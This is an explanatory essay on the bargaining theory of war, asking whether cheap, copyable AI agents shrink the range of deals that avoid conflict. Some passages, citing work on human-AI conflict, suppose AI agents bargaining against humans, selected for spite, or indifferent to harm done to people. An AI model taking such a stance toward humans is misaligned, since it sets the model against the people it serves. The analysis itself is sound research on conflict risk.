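# Low conflict costs for copyable AI agents and the shrinking bargaining range

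## Why the costs of fighting leave room for a deal

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science, treats a war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a province, and either could try to take it by force. Fighting costs both sides something, whoever wins, so there should be ways to divide the province that both would prefer to fighting. The puzzle is why they sometimes fight anyway. Economists reason in much the same way about why lawsuits go to trial and why labor disputes lead to strikes.

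On this theory, the costs of fighting make a peaceful deal possible, so lowering them has drawbacks as well as benefits. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals through their own actions, might have less to lose than a human army. Such an agent could perhaps restart from a backup after a defeat, or fight with software that costs almost nothing to run. If AI agents have less to lose from fighting, is a smaller error enough to end their bargaining?

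Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, argues that if AI lowers the costs of war for both sides as their armies automate, the set of deals that both prefer to war "must shrink". It is less clear whether AI does lower these costs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that growing skill at cyber attack could make cyber conflict less costly and more widespread if defence does not keep pace. Lindsay doubts that war with AI would have low costs in practice. AI makes it easier to destroy the enemy's forces, and both armies in Ukraine have used drones to wage a war of attrition.

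### The costly lottery

Scholars used to explain a war by arguing that the winner stood to gain more than the fighting would cost. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this view gave way from the mid-1990s, and how widely used textbooks now teach war as a bargaining failure. Much of the change goes back to the political scientist James Fearon, especially his article *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon objected that a prize worth fighting for does not explain a fight, because the loser could have conceded the likely result in advance and saved both sides the cost.

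In Fearon's model, sides A and B divide a prize worth 1. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole prize. Win or lose, A bears a cost cA and B bears a cost cB. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. A's expected payoff from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

Assume for the moment that both sides are risk-neutral, so that each values a gamble at its average result. A then prefers to fighting any deal that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any deal in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that A's share stays below p + cB. These two limits are the sides' reservation values, the worst terms that each would accept rather than fight. The shares between them are the bargaining range. Its width is

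(p + cB) − (p − cA) = cA + cB = C.

The chance of winning has dropped out. A stronger A moves the whole range in its own favour without making it any wider or narrower, and the width depends on the two costs alone. (The formula holds as long as both limits fall inside the prize. A side so weak, or so exposed to damage, that its expected result from fighting is negative would accept nothing at all, and the range stops at the edge.)

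Fearon illustrates this with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither will accept less than $30, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more. Either player's share can lie anywhere between $30 and $70, a range of $40, which equals the two costs added together.

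If the cost of fighting falls to $1 each, fighting is worth $49 to either player, and A's share has to lie between $49 and $51. The range is now 95 per cent smaller, even though the players are as evenly matched as before and want the money just as much.

If only A's cost falls to $1 while B still pays $20, the range runs from $49 to $70. A human opponent's costs would therefore leave some room for a deal even with an agent that loses almost nothing by fighting. But the human would lose the deals that were best for them, in which A took between $30 and $49, and A could hold out for at least nearly half the money.

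Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a similar model to conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the winner gets what remains, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A's share in a deal must then lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), a range of width d. (The paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's expected result from fighting, not A's share.) If d is 0.4 and the odds are even, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7, the same as in Fearon's example, where fighting costs $40 out of $100.

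### Why a cheap war is still a waste

In the model, fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal with the same outcome, however low the costs. Low costs alone therefore do not give rational sides a reason to fight. Suppose the players fight over $100 at a cost of $1 each and A wins. A ends up with $99 and B loses $1. If B had handed over the $100 without a fight, both would be a dollar better off. The same reasoning holds if B wins, or if fighting costs each side only a cent. Fearon calls war inefficient *ex post* because both sides can see afterward that they could have had the same outcome without paying for it. The only exception he allows is a side that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

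Before the fight nobody knows who will win, so B has no reason to hand over everything. But both players know that fighting would waste money, and the bargaining range exists because they can agree in advance to share what they would save by not fighting. If fighting costs each player one cent, the range runs only from $49.99 to $50.01, but both players still prefer any split inside it to fighting. For risk-neutral players, the range closes only when fighting is free.

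So low costs shrink the range of deals that both sides would accept, but they do not by themselves give anyone a reason to fight. The result also assumes that p has one true value, whatever the two sides believe about it. If both sides think they will probably win (mutual optimism), they may see no acceptable deal even though one exists.

### Attitudes to risk

The figures so far are for players who do not mind a gamble. Many people, though, would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Fearon shows that such risk aversion widens the bargaining range. If we scale each side's satisfaction so that getting nothing counts as 0 and getting the whole prize counts as 1, the expected value of war to A is still p − cA, whatever A thinks of risk, because a war yields one or the other. A deal yields something in between, and a risk-averse side values a share x of the prize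 at more than x, so it will accept a smaller share than a risk-neutral side would.

Risk aversion can widen the bargaining range a lot. Suppose two players' satisfaction is the square root of their share, a standard textbook form of risk aversion. A costless war at even odds is worth 0.5 to each, and so is a certain quarter of the prize, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Both players therefore prefer any split between $25 and $75 to a costless war. For players like these, low fighting costs could never shrink the range to a couple of dollars.

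A taste for risk has the opposite effect. If satisfaction is the square of the share, half the prize is worth only 0.25, while an even chance of winning everything is worth 0.5. If war still costs each side 0.2, the counterpart of Fearon's $20, then fighting is worth 0.3 to each player, and each needs nearly $55 to match it. Together they want about $110 out of $100, so no deal is possible, even though the war is as expensive as in the original example.

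Which case fits an AI agent is an open question. Fearon sets risk-seeking aside because state leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and a leader who kept staking the state on a gamble would resemble a compulsive gambler. (He allows that Hitler may have been an exception.) That argument is about human leaders and doesn't automatically apply to agents produced by training. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's essay on AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level, lists risk-seeking and spite among the preferences that shrink the bargaining range and so make every other obstacle to a deal worse. A spiteful agent takes some satisfaction in the other side's losses, which partly offsets its own, so it can see a war that does it real damage as only a small loss. Clifton suggests that training could select for spite if it rewards agents more for beating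 their opponents than for doing well in absolute terms. He thinks agents are unlikely to be so extreme that they see conflict as no loss at all.

### Costs relative to the stakes

Fearon notes that cA and cB measure what each side would lose by fighting as a share of what it could gain by winning. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in this sense even if a war between them would do hardly any damage.

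The range can therefore narrow without any change in weapons. If the prize in the earlier example rises from $100 to $2,000 and each player still pays $20 to fight, fighting is worth $980 to each, and A's share has to lie between $980 and $1,020. As a fraction of the prize, each player's cost has fallen from 0.2 to 0.01 and the range from 0.4 to 0.02, the same as if the prize had stayed at $100 and each player's cost had dropped to $1. If the prize shrinks to $10 instead, both players expect to lose money by fighting, so each would accept any split.

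The range is still $40 wide in the $2,000 case, but the dollar size of a mistake about the odds grows with the prize. A player who overestimates its chance of winning by two percentage points overvalues the fight by $2 when the prize is $100 and by $40 when it is $2,000. For errors of this kind, the range's width matters as a share of the prize, so from here on C means the two sides' costs divided by the value of the prize.

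A recent model of bargaining between humans and AI has the same structure. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, defines the AI's cost of conflict as the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce towards its goal if it controlled all resources. Suppose humans can inflict a loss of a fixed size, for example by shutting down certain data centres. If the AI becomes able to produce twenty times as much, the same loss becomes a twentieth as large a fraction of its potential output. The fraction falls because the AI can produce more, even though nobody's weapons have improved and the AI is no harder to damage. Mohseni assumes that the AI's relative cost falls in this way and does not claim to have shown it. If the harm that humans can do grows as fast as the AI's output, the fraction stays the same.

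Goldstein limits the paper to AI systems of roughly human strength. When the gap in power between two sides becomes extreme, as it is between people and the ants they step on, the stronger side's costs of fighting dwindle and strategic models of conflict stop being useful.

The bargaining range also depends on whose losses are counted. Fearon treats each side as a single actor that bears its own losses, and he deliberately leaves out leaders who collect the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI agent could resemble such a leader, since a conflict it chose might do great harm to people and little to the agent itself. Only the harm to itself would restrain the agent, unless it also cared about the harm to people.

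### Why bargains fail all the same

A bargaining range exists whenever fighting has a positive cost, at least if neither side has a taste for risk, so something other than cost must explain why rational sides ever fight. Fearon gives three reasons. First, each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight and an incentive to bluff about it, so neither can find the range just by asking. Second, the sides may face a commitment problem, where both like a deal today but one would have reason to break it later and nobody can hold it to its word. Third, the prize may be indivisible, with none of the few possible settlements falling inside the range, though Fearon finds this less convincing because side payments can usually fill the gap. All of this assumes that decision-makers are rational, and Lake and Wan think the most serious challenge to the theory is to that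 assumption.

Low costs are not on that list, but they change how much harm the listed problems can do. Fearon suggests, without working it out, that private information may be harder to overcome when the bargaining range is small. His example shows why this might be so. A might not know B's exact limit and ask for $55. If fighting costs each side $20, the range extends to $70 and B accepts. If fighting costs each side $1, the range ends at $51 and the same request leads to war.

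## How a small misjudgment ends bargaining when fighting is cheap

When fighting over the $100 cost each side only $1, asking for $4 too much was enough to start a war. How often such errors lead to war depends on their typical size and on what the sides are unsure about, such as who would win or how much the other side would lose by fighting. Simple models can quantify this. Worked figures without a named source are original calculations that show how the models behave. They are not estimates of how often real disputes turn violent.

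### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon shows how such a disagreement can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose fighting over $100 costs each player $20, as before, but each is now certain of winning. Each expects $80 from a fight and will not settle for less, so together they want at least $160 out of $100.

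The same reasoning works for milder optimism. Say A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and B puts its own chance at pB. A will not accept less than pA − cA, and B will not accept less than pB − cB. The prize is worth 1, so a deal can satisfy both of them only if

(pA − cA) + (pB − cB) ≤ 1, which is the same as pA + pB ≤ 1 + C.

If the sides agree about the odds, their estimates sum to 1 and the range is C wide. Each percentage point of combined optimism narrows the range by a point, so no deal exists once the estimates sum to more than 1 + C. When C is 0.4, both sides can believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning and still settle on an even split, but when C is 0.02, they can't once both put their chances above 51 per cent.

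Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means a probability close to 1, the two estimates summed to nearly 1.5. A deal could have satisfied both sides only if their combined costs of fighting were at least about half of what was at stake. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to private information. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew far more than the Russians did about how a decade of reform had improved Japan's army.

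Small errors can end bargaining when conflict costs are low. Suppose each side's estimate of its own chances of winning has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. About two thirds of estimates then fall within five percentage points of the truth, and they are as likely to be too low as too high. The sum of the two errors has a standard deviation of about 0.07 (the square root of 0.05² + 0.05²). The sides reach an impasse whenever this sum is larger than C.

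At C = 0.4, eliminating the bargaining range would take a combined error of more than five and a half standard deviations, which happens less than once in 100 million disputes. The range disappears in about 8 per cent of disputes at C = 0.1 and about 39 per cent at C = 0.02. The figure can't exceed 50 per cent in this model, because in half of all disputes the combined error is pessimistic and makes the bargaining range wider than C.

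The risk of an impasse here depends only on the size of C relative to the errors. If costs fall from 0.1 to 0.02, the sides can keep the risk at 8 per cent by becoming five times as accurate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point instead of five. If the standard deviation stays at five points and each side also overrates itself by five points on average, the risk is still only about one in 90,000 at C = 0.4, but it rises to 50 per cent at C = 0.1 and 87 per cent at C = 0.02.

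The assumption that the errors are independent also matters. Suppose both sides rely on the same faulty report, which overstates A's chance of winning by ten points. A's estimate of its own chances is then ten points too high and B's estimate of its own chances is ten points too low, so the two estimates still sum to 1 and the sides can still agree on a deal.

### The objection that rational sides cannot agree to disagree

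In this model, neither side revises its estimate in response to what the other does. But B's willingness to fight is evidence about B's strength, and a rational A should take it into account.

Fearon lists three reasons leaders might hold conflicting estimates. They might be carried away by emotion, they might reason differently from the same facts because the world is complicated, or they might have different information. Under game theorists' strict definition of rationality, only different information is a rational source of disagreement, because rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusions.

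A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann limits even that source. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any private evidence. Each then arrives at a new probability for some event. If these new probabilities are common knowledge (both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), they must be equal.

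Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, apply related reasoning to the decision to fight. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both then agree to play, they compare dice, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays anything.

Neither Alice nor Bob will play, however good their roll. Suppose Alice has a 4. Three of Bob's six possible rolls are lower and only two are higher, so she should play if Bob would play with any roll. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will play only if he has at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then tie or lose but can't win, so she should refuse, and so should Bob if he has a 4. Now each of them plays only with a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can't win either, and they should refuse with that too. That leaves only players with a 6, who would be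 sure to tie and pay the fee for nothing, so they refuse as well.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for war. They assume that the sides share a prior, that war occurs only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on how the sides behaved in the crisis. They also assume that when war comes, both sides know it is coming. Under these conditions, mutual optimism never leads rational sides to war.

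The proof is by contradiction. Averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares in the settlement. If both sides preferred to fight, their combined chances of winning minus their combined costs, C, would have to be at least as large as their combined shares. Then 1 − C would be at least 1, which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

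So for rational sides in this setting, the risk of an impasse at C = 0.02 would be zero, not 39 per cent. Low costs would make no difference as long as they stayed above zero. Fey and Ramsay also show that the result holds despite some failures of rationality, such as when leaders ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice what the absence of a warning implies. It can fail if leaders rule out the true state of affairs or start from different priors.

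There is little evidence that human leaders reason like Alice. Fearon argues that if private information about military strength often mattered, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances because an opponent stood firm. In 1995 he knew of no clear case, though leaders often revised their view of an opponent's *willingness* to fight. He takes this as a hint that errors of reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than private information does. If so, the percentages for mutual optimism may still be a reasonable guide to human disputes, but they would overstate the risk between ideal reasoners.

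### A demand worth the risk

Rational sides can go to war without being sure they will win. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply to Fey and Ramsay with a model in which one side does not know how strong its opponent is. The uninformed side can make a generous offer that any opponent would accept or a low offer that only a weak opponent would accept. If the opponent is probably weak, the low offer may be the better choice, even though it sometimes leads to war.

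The effect of falling costs is clearer in a model where the opponent's strength varies continuously than in one where the opponent is either strong or weak. Let p again be A's chance of winning. B knows p, but A knows only that it lies in an interval of width W, with every value equally likely, so W measures how far A could misjudge p. A demands a share x of the prize, and B must either accept or fight.

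B accepts A's demand x if it is no more than p + cB. A high p means that B is weak, so a weak B accepts larger demands than a strong B. For any given demand, B accepts when p is above x − cB and fights when p is below it.

Now suppose A raises its demand by a tiny amount, d. If B accepts anyway, A is better off by d. But there is a thin slice of cases, with probability d/W, in which B would have accepted the old demand and fights over the new one. In those cases A would have received p + cB and gets p − cA instead, so it loses cA + cB, or C. Let s be the length of the part of the interval in which B accepts, so that the chance of acceptance is s/W. Raising the demand pays as long as

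d × s/W > C × d/W, or s > C.

A therefore raises its demand until B would accept it over a stretch of the interval only C wide. The chance of peace is then C/W, and the chance of war is 1 − C/W. If C is at least W, A would lose more than it gains by going even slightly above a safe demand, so it makes the safe demand and there is no war.

Suppose A knows that p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so W is 0.2, and the two sides have equal costs. At C = 0.2, A demands half the prize and B always accepts. At C = 0.1, the largest safe demand is 0.45, but A does better by demanding 0.55. B accepts half the time, and A averages 0.475, including the outcomes of wars. At C = 0.02, the largest safe demand is 0.41, but A demands 0.59 and B fights nine times out of ten. A averages 0.491, well above the 0.41 it would get from the safe demand.

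So even if A knows that war is 90 per cent likely, making the demand can still be in its interest. A loses so little if B refuses that it prefers to gamble on the small chance that B is weak.

Even slight uncertainty on A's part can cause this. At C = 0.02, an interval 0.04 wide is enough for an even chance of war, though its midpoint is never more than two percentage points from the true value.

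The same pattern holds in Slantchev and Tarar's formula. A side can make a low offer that only a weak opponent would accept. If g is the difference between a strong and a weak opponent's chances of winning, the side makes this offer unless it thinks the chance that its opponent is strong is above g/(g + C). With g = 0.2, that threshold is 33 per cent at C = 0.4 and 91 per cent at C = 0.02. At the lower value of C, even a side that is 90 per cent sure its opponent is strong will make the low offer.

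A can't settle the matter by asking B how strong it is, because B has reason to bluff. A can learn more from B's actions if they would be too costly or risky for a weak B to copy, as mobilising an army may be. But Fearon points out that such signals often carry a risk of war themselves and can even make war more likely. Proof of strength that B could not fake would remove the problem, if B could give it without losing a military advantage.

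### Whether one more offer would prevent the war

In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay object to how a model of this kind ends. When B rejects the demand, A learns that B is strong, so A would now like to offer better terms. War follows only because the rules don't allow A another offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the countries had a hotline, at least one would use it to make an acceptable offer.

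This describes the example with C = 0.1 fairly well. If B refuses a demand of 0.55, A knows that p is below 0.5. The interval has shrunk to 0.1, which is no wider than C, and A can now safely demand 0.45. At C = 0.02, A learns much less from a refusal. It knows only that p is below 0.58, and the best single demand it could make next would still lead to war 89 per cent of the time. If B treated every demand as final, and A set each one as though it would be the last, A would reach a safe demand on its second try at C = 0.1 but only on its tenth at C = 0.02.

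Slantchev and Tarar make the same point with an opponent that can be very strong, moderately strong or weak. In their example, the uninformed side starts with its least generous offer. After the opponent rejects it, the uninformed side still prefers to risk a middling offer rather than make one that guarantees peace.

A second chance also changes how B behaves. If B expects that refusing 0.55 will bring an offer of 0.45, it has reason to refuse 0.55 even when it is weak, so A can no longer learn anything from the refusal. Slantchev and Tarar model an extreme version of the hotline, in which the side that likes the existing division can always prevent a war by reopening talks, so the dissatisfied side can't fight without its opponent's consent. Every equilibrium of that game is peaceful, and the satisfied side never gives up anything, however strong its opponent may be.

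They find the same feature in Fey and Ramsay's theorem. In one example, each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side with 0.2 would rather fight, but it can't, because its opponent can bring the settlement into effect just by choosing to negotiate. The assumptions rule out war even when one side has good reason to start it and both sides have complete information.

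In the dice game too, Alice can always decline to play and lose nothing. But a country that wants to avoid war with a dissatisfied neighbour has to offer terms the neighbour likes at least as much as fighting. Slantchev and Tarar add that the incentives to reveal information are different. A player with a good roll wants to hide it so that the other player will agree to play, while a strong country in a crisis wants its opponent to know it is strong. The opponent, however, can't easily tell it from a weak country that is bluffing.

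This reply succeeds for any dispute in which one side can attack without the other's consent, but it is less clear that the result should be called mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe their earlier assumptions as a thought experiment and turn to models in which either side can start a war. They find that war and mutual optimism can then each occur without the other. For bargaining models, they use the term only when what the two sides expect to get from fighting adds up to more than the whole prize. They also object that only one side has private information in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so the optimism is not mutual.

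On that stricter definition, the example with C = 0.1 contains no mutual optimism. A puts its own chances at 0.5 on average and B never puts its own above 0.6, so the two estimates never sum to more than 1.1, which is 1 + C. Given what each side believes, there is always a deal that both would prefer to war. They still fight half the time because A passes up the safe demand in the hope of getting more.

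So the disagreement over the name doesn't change the effect of low costs. In their later paper, Fey and Ramsay themselves find that optimism on one side is enough to create some risk of war when either side can start one. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, goes further and argues that mutual optimism is a rational cause of war, because countries find it hard to infer their enemies' motives.

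The formula 1 − C/W depends on A's ability to make one demand and stick to it. Fey and Ramsay cite work by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar in which patient players who share the bargaining power can avoid the gamble. Slantchev and Tarar read that work as showing that the gamble is one possible outcome among several. The 90 per cent risk at C = 0.02 therefore applies to one bargaining procedure, and another could produce a much lower risk.

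### Frequent wars with small losses

Lower conflict costs may make wars more common, but they also make each war less destructive for the fighters. Expected destruction is the chance of war multiplied by its cost, which in the model of uncertain strength is C × (1 − C/W). The figures below use W = 0.2.

| Costs of fighting (C) | Chance of war | Expected destruction, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
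| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 3.75% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 3.75% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 1.8% |
| 0.002 | 99% | 0.2% |

Expected destruction is highest when C is half of W. If costs fall from 0.2 to 0.1, the sides go from certain peace to losing an average of 5 per cent of the prize. As costs fall further, the sides fight more often but lose less on average. At C = 0.002 they almost always fight, but the losses are too small to matter much to either side.

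More frequent war may matter a good deal to bystanders, even if each war does the fighters little harm. C covers only the losses of the two sides, and a cyber attack that does little damage to the attacker and its target could still cut off a hospital. Suppose that every war also does bystanders harm worth 30 per cent of the prize, however small the fighters' losses. The expected harm to bystanders is then zero at C = 0.2, 15 per cent of the prize at C = 0.1 and 27 per cent at C = 0.02. Adding the fighters' own expected losses gives a total of 20 per cent at C = 0.1 and almost 29 per cent at C = 0.02, so as C falls, the total keeps rising even after the fighters' expected losses have begun to fall.

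That depends on bystanders suffering as much in a war where the fighters lose little as in one where they lose a lot. If the fighters lose less because weapons become more precise and less destructive, harm to bystanders could fall along with C, and the total would rise and fall with the fighters' losses. If they lose less because they can restore whatever is destroyed on their own side, the change does not protect anyone else.

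### When the uncertainty is about costs

Two sides can agree about who would win and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Fearon's main example is the crisis of July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders gave these warnings little weight because Russia had every reason to make them whether or not it meant to fight, and the German foreign secretary wrote that he expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's account, they misjudged Russia's willingness to fight, which in the bargaining model depends on cB, the cost of war to B relative to the stakes.

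Now suppose both sides know p, but A knows only that B's cost lies between a and b, with every value equally likely. A again makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It will demand at least p, so its demand is p + z, where z is the extra A tries to get by exploiting B's wish to avoid a war. B fights if its cost is below z.

The best demand follows from the same kind of comparison as before. If A raises z by a tiny amount, d, it gains d whenever B still accepts, which has probability (b − z)/(b − a). With probability d/(b − a), the increase turns a deal into a war. A then gets p − cA in place of p + z and loses z + cA. The gain and the loss balance when

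b − z = z + cA, so that z = (b − cA)/2.

The chance of war is the chance that B's cost lies between a and z, which works out as

(b − cA − 2a) / (2(b − a)).

If this is negative, A makes a safe demand and there is no war.

If war costs A 0.05 and B between 0.05 and 0.35, A's best z is 0.15. B fights if its cost is below that, which happens one time in three. If every cost is a tenth as large, so that A's is 0.005 and B's is between 0.005 and 0.035, A's best z falls to 0.015, but the chance of war is still one third. The two sides' combined expected loss falls from 5 per cent of the prize to 0.5 per cent.

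The chance of war stays the same because A's uncertainty about B's costs has shrunk along with the costs. If B could lose at most 3.5 per cent of the prize by fighting, A can't be wrong about B's costs by more than that. A's uncertainty about B's strength need not shrink in this way. A can be just as unsure whether B's defences will hold after software makes attacks cheaper, so W can stay at 0.2 while C falls to 0.02. If W did shrink in proportion to C, the chance of war in that model would not change either.

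The model of uncertain costs always has a bargaining range, since both sides agree on p and fighting costs both of them something. Fey and Ramsay conclude in their later paper that mutual optimism, as they define it, can't arise when the sides are unsure only about costs. War happens because A asks for more than B will give, and A risks this only when the uncertainty is fairly wide. If b is less than twice a, A never takes the risk, even if fighting costs A nothing.

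The effect on the chance of war depends on whose costs fall. If only A's cost drops tenfold in the original example, from 0.05 to 0.005, while B's stays between 0.05 and 0.35, the chance of war rises from 33 to 41 per cent because A has less to lose from a refusal. If only B's costs drop tenfold, the chance of war falls to zero. A could gain at most 3.5 per cent of the prize by exploiting B's wish for peace and would lose 5 per cent in a war, so it makes the safe demand. In this model, an AI agent with very low costs would therefore be more dangerous when it makes the demands than when it answers them.

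When strength is uncertain, by contrast, the two sides' costs affect the chance of war only through their sum, C. If each side's cost starts at 0.1 and W is 0.2, a tenfold fall in either side's cost lowers C from 0.2 to 0.11 and raises the chance of war from zero to 45 per cent, whichever side makes the demand.

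## When lower costs do not make fighting more likely

In the model of uncertain costs, cutting every cost to a tenth left the chance of war at one third. Some political scientists go further and argue that costs have almost no effect on whether two sides fight, as long as both sides know them. If they are right, AI could greatly lower the costs of war without making war more common.

### Whether bargaining cancels out known costs

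In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that rational sides take into account everything they both know when they bargain. A offers B more if both know that B's army is strong, and less if both know that a war would ruin B, and B accepts either offer. Only what A doesn't know can lead it to ask for too much.

Gartzke compares a state to an archer who adjusts her aim for every condition that regularly affects the arrow, so that her remaining misses come from things peculiar to each shot. A state that regularly asked for too much would likewise learn to ask for less, so when it errs, it should ask for too little about as often as too much. Gartzke concludes that about half of the crises in which war is a real possibility should end in war, and that even the best forecast of which crises those are will be little better than chance. Costs still help explain why most pairs of countries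 never reach such a crisis.

Gartzke uses Fearon's example, in which A and B divide $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs A $20. A knows only that B's cost of fighting lies between zero and some upper limit, which is at most $50. In Gartzke's solution, A offers just enough to satisfy B if its cost were average, so B fights if its cost is below average and accepts otherwise. If every cost in the range is equally likely, the chance of war is 50 per cent whatever the upper limit is.

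### The dispute over trade

Countries that trade a lot with each other seldom fight. Many scholars thought this was because war usually interrupts trade, a loss economists call an opportunity cost. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) reject that explanation in *Investing in the Peace*. They argue that if one country knows the other has trade to lose, it will demand more.

In their example, fighting over $100 costs A $20 and costs B anything from $0 to $40. A offers B $30, and B fights if its cost is below $20. If peace also preserves trade worth $10 to each side, A can cut its offer to $20, because $20 plus the trade is worth the same to B as the original $30. B still fights if its cost is below $20, so the chance of war stays at 50 per cent.

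Gartzke and colleagues allow one exception. If war would cost B between $50 and $90, B could not expect to gain by fighting and would accept any offer. They think trade can raise costs this far only in minor disputes.

Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in this solution. A does better by offering B $40 instead of $30. A gives up $10 when B would have accepted $30, but it avoids half of the wars, which are expensive for A too. The table compares the offers in the two papers.

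| | A's offer to B | Chance of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade, Gartzke and colleagues | $30 | 50% | $50 |
| No trade, Polachek and Xiang | $40 | 25% | $52.50 |
| Trade, Gartzke and colleagues | $20 | 50% | $60 |
| Trade, Polachek and Xiang | $40 | 0% | $70 |

With trade, B has no reason to refuse $40, even if it loses nothing by fighting. The deal and the trade are together worth $50 to B, the same amount it expects from a war.

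The two papers differ in how A chooses its offer. Gartzke and colleagues have A base its offer on the average opponent, which leaves out A's own loss if B refuses. Polachek and Xiang have A choose the offer with the best average result for itself. Since both papers describe A as making its best offer, Polachek and Xiang's method is the right one. Gartzke and colleagues also analyse a version in which B can make a counteroffer, but B also bases its offer on the average opponent, so the same objection applies.

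Polachek and Xiang also give a general formula for the chance of war, in which B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, A's cost is c1, and trade is worth b1 to A and b2 to B. The chance of war is (1 − c1)/2 without trade and (1 − c1 − b1 − b2)/2 with it, or zero if that is negative. A dollar of trade therefore lowers the risk by the same amount whichever side would lose it. If only B benefits from trade, A reduces its offer, but only by half of B's benefit. In the $100 example, A would then offer $35 and the chance of war would be 12.5 per cent.

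The odds of winning do not appear in this formula, so Gartzke's argument holds for known differences in strength. It fails for known costs because they change how much A risks by making a tough demand. The same correction applies to his 1999 example. If A makes its best offer there, the chance of war is at most 30 per cent, and it is zero if B's cost can't exceed $20. The chance would reach 50 per cent only if fighting cost A nothing.

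### Trade as a way to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues have another explanation for peace between trading partners. A country can show that it is willing to fight by sacrificing valuable trade. In their model, one country can cut off trade before the other makes a demand. It keeps trading if it would rather settle, but if it is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway and so gives up less by ending it early. The other country can then offer it better terms once it has shown its resolve.

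During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt on 31 October, and on 5 November the United States began selling pounds. It also threatened to block Britain's access to International Monetary Fund reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire on 6 November. On one reading, the United States showed its resolve by putting a shared financial system at risk, without having to use force.

Polachek and Xiang reply that such a signal works only because it is costly to send. Both explanations therefore depend on lost trade. If an agent lost very little from any disruption, its opponents would learn less from seeing it cut ties.

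### When a more valuable prize makes war less likely

The costs in these models are relative to the stakes, so they fall when a side starts to care more about the prize. Malone and Spaniel (2021) show in *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* that this can make war less likely when one side is unsure about its opponent's material costs. A high valuation brings the opponent's possible reservation values closer together, which encourages the uncertain side to make a safer offer.

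The same is true of the model of uncertain costs. In the earlier example, A's cost of war was 0.05, B's was between 0.05 and 0.35, and the chance of war was about 33 per cent. If B comes to value the prize twice as much, the same material losses amount to only 0.025 to 0.175 of the prize's value to B, and the chance of war falls to 25 per cent. If A's valuation doubles instead, the chance rises to 37.5 per cent.

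Higher costs can also make war more likely if they are harder to estimate. Suppose A knows that war would cost B between 0.05 and 0.10, while A's own cost is still 0.05. A makes a demand that B would accept whatever its cost. Now suppose a new weapon could do B much more damage, but A can't tell how well B has protected itself, and the top of the range rises to 0.35. B's average cost rises from 0.075 to 0.20, and the chance of war rises from zero to one third. If B removed the weak points that A could not assess, its costs would fall and so would the risk of war.

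### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

These calculations all assume that A makes one final offer. In another paper from 2011, *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay look for results that do not depend on who makes offers, in what order or how often.

Fey and Ramsay rely on a theorem from economics, the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an equivalent game in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no game of this kind can guarantee peace, no bargaining procedure can. They also require agreements to be voluntary, so a side can always choose war over a settlement it thinks is worse.

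They first consider sides that know the odds of winning but not each other's costs of fighting. In this case, under any bargaining procedure, a side with a higher private cost is no more likely to end up at war than the same side with a lower one. They compare this case with Britain's position in the 1930s, when the Foreign Office knew a good deal about German armaments but was unsure how far Hitler would go.

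If costs fall and A knows it, A changes its demand, and the risk of war can then rise, fall or stay the same. The earlier result is different because it compares a tough B with a reluctant B when A can't tell them apart.

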